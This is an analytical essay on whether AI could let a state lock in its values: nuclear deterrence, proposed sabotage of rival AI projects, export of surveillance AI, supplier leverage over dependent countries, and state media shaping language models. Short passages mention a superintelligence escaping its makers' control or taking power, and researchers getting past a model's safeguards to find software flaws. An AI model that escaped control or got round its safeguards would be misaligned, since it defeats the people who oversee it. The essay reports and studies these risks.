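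The American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more careful. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, and he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946. In June 1948 he blocked the land routes to West Berlin, but when American and British aircraft supplied the city, he accepted defeat even though his army could have taken it. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking during the Berlin crisis. Stalin still completed the communist takeover of Eastern Europe in these years. American nuclear weapons may have kept him from going further, but they didn't make him change his own regime or give up territory he already held.

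### Which of these limits would apply to AI

The arsenal's small size matters most, because it meant that the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what a government would do if it could safely disarm everyone else, but better evidence that a country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still be far from dominating the world. The United States also needed aircraft, maps of its targets and soldiers to hold the ground. A country with the first superintelligence would also have to turn it into military force, which would depend on how quickly its industry could expand.

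Concern about mass casualties would be less of an obstacle for a country that leads in AI. According to Dialogue Review, the American public might not have accepted the bombing of twenty Soviet cities. A country that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would find it much easier to win support. Some people would still object to ruling foreigners without their consent, but many governments built empires despite that objection.

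Bostrom also thinks that human leaders are reluctant to risk everything for an even chance of doubling what they have, and that plotters fear betrayal by their allies. He expects a superintelligence acting for itself to have neither worry. But if the AI obeyed a government, the leaders' fears would still matter, because they would have to stake the country on the AI's prediction that an untried operation would work. Loyal AI soldiers would do more to remove the fear of betrayal than the fear of losing everything, since generals and legislators could no longer refuse to take part.

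American leaders also thought they had more time. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a 1949 intelligence report said that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953 and could not have one before 1950. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report. A government that expects to stay ahead for years has little reason to do something drastic now.

This could easily happen again with AI. Western aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air after the Soviet test, but some American officials still refused to believe the result. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that no evidence as clear as those particles would reveal the arrival of a superintelligence. The leading country might not know how far ahead it was until its rivals had caught up.

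It would also have less time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human deliberation would not speed up nearly as much. At ten times the normal pace, a monopoly like the American one would last about five months. A legislature might still be debating when the monopoly ended. Or a president and a few advisers might act alone, and the values they imposed on the world would be their own, not necessarily the nation's.

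### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

No country today has a nuclear monopoly like the one the United States had in the 1940s. A nuclear power protects itself with a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could devastate the attacker. This limits even a much stronger country, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained to 80,000 Hours in 2026. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters such as its territory or its government's survival, because Russia could threaten to use nuclear weapons.

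A country that leads in AI could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot down whatever was fired. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these methods reliable enough.

Submarines are probably the hardest to deal with. They are quiet, the ocean is enormous, and radar hardly works under water. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same time. If a rival has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 54% chance of destroying all 12. To raise that to 99%, it would need about a 99.92% chance of destroying each one. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. If a submarine carrying 200 escaped and the attacker's defences stopped 95% of its warheads, ten would still get through.

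The chances might not be independent, since a new way of detecting submarines could work against all of them or none. That would make complete success more likely than 54%. But the attacker couldn't test the whole operation in advance, and a president would have to trust that the AI had found every submarine.

Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to find, and AI is good at sorting through satellite images. But the defending country can respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys and driving the launchers faster, none of which requires good AI. Shooting down missiles is harder still. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He and Lalwani are least certain about AI-assisted hacking of command networks. Even with that threat, however, Britain's submarines carry a letter from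 the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and Russia has a partly automatic system for the same purpose.

Pimpale (2026), by contrast, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost, more than physical limits, has protected nuclear forces. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, nobody can afford a complete defence. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could do most of the design and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, cutting its cost to about a tenth. A country with a large AI lead could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices.

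By Pimpale's own figures for two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and making and launching the rockets accounts for the other 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of that saving because production includes a lot of office work, and because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. But a cut that large is still a lot to expect without better robots, which he says his forecast doesn't need.

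Cheap decoys could also undo much of the saving. Suppose interceptors fall to $100,000 each, as in Pimpale's example, but each $1 million missile releases ten convincing decoys. The defence then needs eleven interceptors for each missile, costing $1.1 million in total, so it no longer has a clear cost advantage.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the weaker country could respond. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only buy time for a country to improve its defences, and that a country without comparable AI wouldn't improve them fast enough. But the Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who hide weapons as much as those who look for them, for instance by generating fake signals and controlling underwater drones that imitate submarines. If the weaker country is a few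 months behind, its deterrent will probably survive if AI takes years to transform military industry, but nobody can be confident of that if the transformation takes only months.

Nuclear deterrence also protects some countries much more than others. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and the rest either rely on nuclear-armed allies or have no such protection. A country that leads in AI might therefore be able to coerce most of the world's governments without being able to neutralize nuclear-armed submarines. But its values wouldn't be locked in globally as long as Russia, China or another nuclear power remained free to hold different ones.

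### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Countries that fear a rival's AI might attack it before it is finished. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to building a superintelligence, others threaten to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each state has a reason to do this because a superintelligence might escape its makers' control or give them control of everyone else. If every state believes the threats, none will try to build a superintelligence.

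As long as it worked, this would prevent any single country from gaining military dominance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that it would be stable. States would need to be able to see their rivals' progress and interfere with it, so each project's security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high now, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

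States would also need to agree on what should trigger an attack, which is difficult because nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only before the leader has trained AI good enough to preserve its lead. But an early attack has to rely on weaker evidence and is harder to justify to allies or a country's own citizens.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence but raises a further problem with it. AI companies may become so good at protecting their systems that hacking and secret sabotage stop working. Only the threat of missile strikes would then remain, and a government might doubt that its rival would risk a war over a data centre.

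In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of deterrence that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an unbeatable advantage. They argue that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anybody recommends it, so it is better to agree in advance on measures that make the situation stable. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would succeed. A government that noticed the danger too late might attack and still fail to stop its rival.

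### Whether conquest changes a country's values

A country that won such a contest might not try to change anybody's values. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on dangerous technology. The United States would then control what China could build, while the Communist Party went on governing by its own values.

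Victors who tried to change a defeated country have had very different results. West Germany and Japan became democracies under occupation after 1945 and remained so after the occupations ended in the 1950s. Both were industrial countries with fairly homogeneous populations, and both had elected parliaments and competing parties before their dictatorships. Fear of the Soviet Union also gave them a reason to cooperate with the Americans. Both still differed from the United States. Japan kept its emperor, and the Germans wrote a constitution that drew on their own earlier one.

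The communist governments of Eastern Europe had about forty years to change people's values, and they controlled the schools, the newspapers and the police. In 1989 it became clear that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would not send troops to save them, and within about a year they had all lost their monopoly on power. Germany comes closest to an experiment, because different conquerors imposed opposite systems on two parts of the same nation. In 1990 most East Germans voted for parties that wanted to join West Germany. But West Germany was much richer, so the vote doesn't show that they preferred liberal values for their own sake.

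In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies removed the Taliban in 2001 and spent twenty years supporting an elected government. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten compared seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreigners replaced a country's government, to see which countries became more democratic. They found that success depended on whether the country was already economically developed, had a fairly homogeneous population and had some experience of representative government. Organising elections and building democratic institutions was not enough. According to a Belfer Center policy brief on this research, weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but also the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

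Afghanistan falls outside the period the study covers but fits its conclusion, since it was poor, ethnically divided and had little experience of elected government. The study has only seventy cases, and few of those countries had every favourable condition, so West Germany and Japan may have a large effect on the result. The study also measures only democracy, which is one of several things a conqueror might want to spread. Czechoslovakia was industrial and had been a democracy between the world wars, but neither helped communism take root there.

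Foreign-imposed governments often fail in more violent ways. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) examined two centuries of cases and found that imposing a government made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and did not make the intervening and target countries less likely to fight each other later. More than 40% of target countries have a civil war within ten years, according to an essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*. Some would have had one anyway, because foreign powers often intervene in places that are already unstable.

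Altogether, this is fairly strong evidence that conquest does not reliably spread the conqueror's values. The most successful occupations gave people a system that many of them already knew and had their own reasons to keep.

### An occupier that needs no consent

One reply is that a country with advanced AI could ignore all of this. The Afghan government collapsed when its soldiers stopped fighting, but machines that replaced local soldiers and officials would not change sides or add to the occupier's war dead. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind-control technology let it prevent any internal challenge.

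This reply largely succeeds for lock-in. As with economic dominance, lock-in would not require the losers to share the winner's values if they could never resist. If the occupier had also defeated every rival, no free country would be left to shelter rebels, as Pakistan sheltered the Taliban, or to show people a better life, as West Germany did for East Germans.

The Soviet Union ended its occupation of Eastern Europe, and the United States its occupation of Afghanistan, because their leaders decided that staying wasn't worth it. The Soviet Union still had hundreds of thousands of troops in Eastern Europe in 1989, and the United States had the military strength to stay in Afghanistan. Automated occupation would be cheaper, which removes one reason to leave, but a later government might still come to think the occupation was wrong. Permanent rule abroad would therefore depend on the ruling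 country first locking in its values at home.

This is especially awkward for a democracy, which, unlike a dictatorship, claims to need the consent of the people it governs. If the United States ruled the world without giving foreigners a vote, it would violate the principle it claimed to be spreading. If it gave everyone an equal vote, Americans would have about 4% of the votes. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31%. A worldwide electorate might therefore vote to end the liberal order. The United States could prevent this with a constitution that no majority could change, but it would have to enforce that constitution on billions of people who had never agreed to it.

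## Exported surveillance tools and dependence on a foreign supplier

A country can also gain influence over foreign governments by selling them AI. Some AI systems, such as facial recognition cameras, help a government watch and control its citizens, which makes its rule more secure. Others become so important to the buyer's economy that the seller can demand concessions by threatening to cut off access. Neither effect requires anyone in the buying country to adopt the seller's beliefs, though some products, such as chatbots, may repeat their maker's opinions.

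### Who buys surveillance AI from China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), found 1,636 deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China made the most deals (250), followed by the United States (215). They collected the deals from company announcements and news reports, so they will have missed any that both sides kept secret. The data also end before the current generation of AI.

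The size of China's export industry alone does not seem to explain its many surveillance deals. The researchers compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had sold the other anything in a category. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was about as likely as other countries to export the other goods, but the gap between China and other exporters was 47 percentage points wider for surveillance AI.

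China's surveillance exports also go disproportionately to less democratic countries. The study defines autocracies and weak democracies as countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale, which rates political systems from −10 to 10. These countries were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after subtracting the equivalent difference for other technologies. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 2 and 42. The study found no such bias in American exports.

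Company bans on sales to dictators don't explain the difference between American and Chinese exports. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced relevant bans, the first in 2018, and American surveillance exports already leaned towards mature democracies before then. Chinese products may suit dictators better. In earlier work, the same researchers found that Chinese companies with police contracts gained access to government data, such as street-camera video, that they could use to train their systems. These companies then became more likely to export.

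China is far from a monopoly supplier, however. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample made 8.5 surveillance AI deals, and only 2.2 of them were with China. If China had sold nothing, many of these governments could have bought similar systems elsewhere.

### What happens after unrest

The researchers also tested whether governments buy these systems in response to protests and other unrest, which they measured from news reports. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year.

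This result is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between calm and troubled countries, because the study compares each country with itself in other years and removes trends common to all countries. Purchases did not rise before the unrest began. The researchers found no similar increase in imports of other advanced technologies from China, in imports of surveillance AI from the United States, or in purchases by mature democracies. Imports of Chinese weapons did follow a similar pattern, which suggests that governments were looking for several ways to control their populations.

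The evidence is fairly thin. The simplest version of the test misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the versions with more controls only just pass it. Yearly data also can't show whether unrest or camera purchases came first within a year. A government that had decided on a crackdown might buy cameras and provoke protests in the same few months. Even so, the most likely reading is that unrest increases demand for these systems.

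The study provides much weaker evidence that the systems damage democracy. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest had a larger decline in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. An increase of one standard deviation in these imports was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 on an index that covers factors such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. That is a large fall, since the index's standard deviation among these countries is only about 0.6. But Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the imports and the decline may result from a government's move towards tighter control.

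Another reason for caution is that the researchers estimated a decline of about the same size when they repeated the comparison with surveillance AI from the United States, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. If both estimates are right, the decline depends on a government under pressure wanting surveillance, not on which country supplied it.

Mature democracies that imported Chinese systems showed no such decline. Courts, opposition parties and a free press may limit what the police can do with the cameras. It is also possible that these governments bought the systems for other reasons, such as managing traffic or catching thieves.

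The researchers also counted how many autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest did so, compared with five of the 23 others. This difference could be due to chance. If the imports had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 11% of the time.

### Many entrenched regimes with different values

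If surveillance AI does help governments stay in power, it would help with entrenchment but do little for fidelity. The Chinese deals include sales to Laos, where a communist party rules, and to Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that bases its laws on Islam. Both governments can use the same kind of camera to find their critics without having to share any of the Chinese Communist Party's beliefs.

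If dozens of governments used exported surveillance tools to make themselves permanent, the range of values that the world's future rulers could hold might shrink a great deal. If every powerful state did this, the result could even be global value lock-in. But each regime would lock in its own values, so the supplier's values would be locked in only in its own country.

Some of those regimes might also become rivals. A ruler who no longer fears his own people needs a foreign protector less and can spend more on his army. Communist China, for example, accepted Soviet help with industry and weapons in the 1950s and later turned against the Soviet Union.

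China could benefit from surveillance exports even if they don't spread its values. Caplan argued that free countries weaken totalitarian ones by showing people a better life. If surveillance AI stopped some countries from becoming democracies, Chinese citizens would have fewer successful democracies to compare with their own system, and fewer governments would criticise it. The exports would then help the Communist Party entrench itself at home. This benefit is probably small as long as the large, rich democracies survive, since their example threatens the party most.

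### What a supplier can withdraw

A government that buys a camera system outright can usually keep using it after a quarrel with the seller. Other kinds of AI need continuing help from abroad, and the supplier's leverage depends on what the customer could still use if that help stopped.

| What the country imports | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| A model hosted on the supplier's computers | Access ends immediately |
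| Cloud computing | Services stop, and moving data and software elsewhere may take months |
| Software updates | The system keeps running but becomes less secure and falls behind |
| AI chips | Existing chips keep working, but the country can't easily replace them or add more |
| Downloaded model weights | The country keeps its copies and can run and modify them |

Open-weight models are a poor source of leverage. As Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad, but China has much less power to cut off their users than it would if the same number of people used a hosted model. Users still need chips to run the models, though, and developers can decide not to publish the next version.

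Chips and hosted models also differ in how long a supplier's threat to cut off a customer remains useful. The supplier of a hosted model can end access within hours, but the customer may be able to switch to a competitor almost as fast if one exists. A supplier of physical equipment can't cut off a country as easily, but the country also needs longer to replace the equipment. In 2020 Britain ordered its telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks, and gave them until the end of 2027.

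### The American and Chinese export programmes

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote what the US government calls full-stack AI exports. According to the law firm Steptoe, a full-stack package includes chips and servers, AI models, security software, data systems, and cloud and networking services. A customer that buys the whole package from American companies would depend on them for nearly everything in the table above.

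The Commerce Department launched the programme in October 2025, but Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes its rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Groups of companies submitted 78 proposals between April and June 2026, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Packages the department approves may get government finance, faster export licences and help from American diplomats and officials.

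William Kimmitt, the official in charge, wants the world's AI infrastructure to be "built on American technology, standards, and values", in the words of the US Department of Commerce's invitation for proposals. The programme could clearly spread American technology, and perhaps technical standards, since other companies will want their products to work with whatever a country has already installed. It is much less clear how it would spread American values, because chips work equally well in a democracy or a monarchy. The United States has agreed, for example, to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates without requiring its hereditary rulers to hold free elections.

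China's longer-running counterpart, the Digital Silk Road, dates from 2015. It is the technological part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Chinese companies build mobile networks, undersea cables, data centres and city-wide camera systems, often with loans from Chinese state banks. Huawei's "Safe City" system in Laos, one of the 2015 deals in the surveillance study, is a typical project.

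Trade data don't support the common suspicion that China uses aid and construction to push its surveillance systems on poor countries. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and that Chinese construction and infrastructure investment did not rise in years of unrest as surveillance imports did. The buyers mostly seem to have wanted the systems. This limits how much credit or blame China deserves for what those governments do, although China could still use their dependence later.

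### The shutdown of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can cut off access to a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

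The government was worried about hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were back in service on 1 July.

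Until then, export controls on AI had mainly concerned chips and other technology that companies send abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply these controls to people who merely use a model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that in October the government still hadn't published its rules for releasing advanced models. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

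The shutdown shows that the United States can cut off foreign users before they have time to prepare. It provides little evidence about whether this power can change how other countries behave, because the American government wasn't asking them for anything. The shutdown also harmed American users just as much as foreign ones. To use such a cut-off as a threat, a government would need companies to know who and where their customers are, so that it could punish one country without shutting down the service at home.

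### How much a threat could achieve

A customer should give in to a supplier's threat only if being cut off would hurt it more than the concession. Suppose that losing a supplier costs a country 0.5% of a year's national income each month until it finds a replacement, which takes six months, for a total loss of 3%. To avoid that loss, a government might well accept a bad trade deal or let the supplier build a military base, but it would hardly agree to hold an election it expected to lose.

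A foreign supplier would have more leverage if AI did most of a country's work and nobody else sold anything comparable. A loss of 5% a month for two years would add up to more than a year's income. The threat of such a loss could force much bigger concessions, but the supplier would need a much larger and more lasting lead than the few months that separate the best public American and Chinese models.

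Carrying out a threat to cut off supply also makes the threat less effective next time. A commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable interruption of American AI pushes companies and governments towards Chinese alternatives. Earlier cut-offs encouraged their targets to become self-sufficient. When the Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers in 1960, China didn't return to Soviet leadership, and it tested its own atomic bomb four years later. American restrictions in 2019 and 2020 badly damaged Huawei's phone business, but in 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. In both cases, China had the size and resources to replace what it had lost. Laos could not do the same, though it might find another supplier.

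Suppliers have also asked for rather ordinary things so far. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours about a technology agreement between the United States and Britain that was supposed to bring new data centres. In December 2025 the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations. If this is typical, a dependent country should expect pressure over trade and security much more often than over its political values.

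Dependence could turn into control if a government used foreign AI to run its police and army. The supplier could disarm the government by ending access, or send an update that changed whose orders the AI followed. A ruler in that position could not break away as Tito and Mao did. Most governments would presumably see this danger and insist on systems they could inspect and operate themselves. Very poor countries, or rulers about to lose power, might accept the risk anyway.

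### What middle powers could do

Leicht uses the term "middle powers" for countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which are too rich to ignore but can't match the United States or China across the whole AI industry. He thinks that by default they will suffer AI's disruption but get few of its benefits, because they don't build the best models. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise them to compete at adapting the best models to their governments and economies, where they think middle powers could win.

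That advice requires reliable access to the models, which usually belong to American companies. Leicht suggests that a country offer to host new data centres, which AI companies badly need, in return for a promise to sell it any model they sell in the United States. He thinks this could work if the country can get a large data centre running in one to two years. He favours deals with companies over deals with the US government, which can easily tie technology to other disputes, as Britain discovered. A company with billions of dollars invested in a country would have its own reasons to lobby against cutting off its access.

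Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, objected that companies would be powerless if the American government decided to act. He cited reports that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos. Leicht called the shutdown a red herring. It would not have broken a promise of equal treatment, because Americans lost access too. He mainly worries that the United States might keep models for its own economy while denying them to others, and he thinks security concerns would usually be weak then. For the most dangerous models, he expects allies to need shared security standards as well.

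His answer is reasonable for ordinary commercial disputes, but equal access does not protect a country that has built its hospitals or tax system around a model if that model becomes unavailable to everyone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more weight on portability, the ability to switch suppliers. In the example above, a country that could switch in one month instead of six would lose 0.5% of a year's income instead of 3%, so a threat would give the supplier correspondingly less leverage. Brookings recommends that these countries build up their strengths in industrial AI, so that others depend on them in turn, rather than seek self-sufficiency. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) similarly recommends that they bargain through small coalitions.

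The most ambitious option is for a group of democracies to build a leading model themselves. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. He thinks the large democracies outside the United States could afford this, but doubts that any finance ministry would agree to pay its share. The project would have no obvious way to earn the money back. Although meant to end dependence on the United States, it would at first need millions of American-designed chips and probably American coding tools. To get those chips, the coalition might have to threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and South Korean memory needed to make them.

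A cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the leaders would protect its members from a sudden loss of service. Leicht argues that it would not help if the leading country could use those few months to gain an advantage that keeps growing. The project might also fall further behind if American companies stopped showing their best models to the public.

Leicht doubts the $500 billion project will happen. Without it, the middle powers' best protection is that American AI still depends on things they make, such as ASML's machines. That AI could eventually help American companies make those things at home, so the middle powers will probably get better terms if they negotiate soon.

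## National values inside exported AI models

A country that imports AI may also import the opinions built into it. Unlike a chip, a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) answers questions about history, politics and morals, and its answers partly reflect its developers' choices. Language models are probably more likely than any other export to spread a country's values.

### How values get into a model

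Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge and many of the opinions common in that text. In the next stage, post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers use this stage to teach the model manners, moral judgements and which requests to refuse. A company that runs the model as an online service can then add hidden instructions and filters.

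| Source of values | What it affects | Included in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Knowledge and common opinions | Yes |
| Post-training | Tone, moral judgements and refusals | Yes |
| Instructions and filters around the service | Blocked questions and deleted answers | No |

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes how Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot responds to some political questions by ending the conversation and erasing it from the user's history. A downloaded model can't do this unless its new owner builds a similar system. The owner can also change the model itself by training it further (fine-tuning).

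### Chinese rules and American choices

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy, freedom and patriotism as the Communist Party understands them. The rules also ban content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

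*Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) describes the technical standards that followed in 2024. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. In tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A state standards institute and Fudan University published 2,100 practice questions, a third of them about socialist values. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the registration China requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

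These rules cover services offered to the public in China, including those of foreign companies. They don't require a Chinese company to censor the weights it publishes for foreigners. But if the company teaches its model the restrictions in post-training, the published weights will contain them unless it trains a separate version for export.

The United States has no comparable law, so American companies mostly decide for themselves what their models should say. Companies usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and define harm themselves. The government has some influence as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. The order doesn't restrict what companies offer everyone else, although a company may prefer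 to maintain one model for all its customers.

The American values in a model are therefore mainly those of a few companies and of the people who write English on the internet, and most Americans had no say in them.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They chose subjects that the Chinese government had censored on social media or blocked on Wikipedia, as well as events from Human Rights Watch reports. When they asked in Chinese, the refusal rates of the four Chinese models were 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

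DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

The most likely explanation for the Chinese models' refusals is that companies deliberately restricted them to comply with the law. Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English to check whether the models had instead learned to refuse from censored text. Refusals fell somewhat, but language made much less difference than whether a model was Chinese or American. The gap between Chinese and American models mostly disappeared on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the law took effect, though its university origins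 may also have mattered.

Seven of the nine models date from 2023, which limits how far the study's results apply to current models. However, the two from 2025 showed the same pattern. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions, and GPT-4o refused none.

This kind of censorship appears in Russian models as well as Chinese ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for GigaChat and YandexGPT when users asked about political figures in Russian.

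American models sometimes apply other countries' restrictions too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers in Australia asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% concerning five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Two of the other models refused nothing, so American developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

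### State media in other countries' models

A government can also influence models it doesn't control by filling the internet with its own text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this process in six studies.

The researchers began with CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

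Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so the researchers gave the developers' models the first half of each of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases word for word, which suggests that their training text included those phrases.

To measure the effect of such text, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on state-scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000 articles, its answer to whether China was an autocracy had changed from yes to no.

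Other text from the Chinese internet also made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled articles about similar events from the same dates. This is good evidence that the government's wording matters, not just the use of Chinese or the choice of subjects. But a small amount of text added at the end of a model's training may affect it more than the same text mixed into trillions of words.

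The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in two languages. Nine assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose that answer about half the time.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is only a correlation, and people who write in Vietnamese or Turkmen may differ from people who write in English for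 reasons other than state media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of each study have other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all six studies together.

This route works best in a country's own language, which limits how far it can spread the country's values. In the Llama experiment, the effect also appeared in other languages, but was strongest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. Vietnamese state media will therefore mostly affect what models tell Vietnamese speakers, many of whom already live under that government. This may help to entrench a regime at home, but it gives the regime little influence elsewhere. China has somewhat more, since Taiwan uses traditional Chinese.

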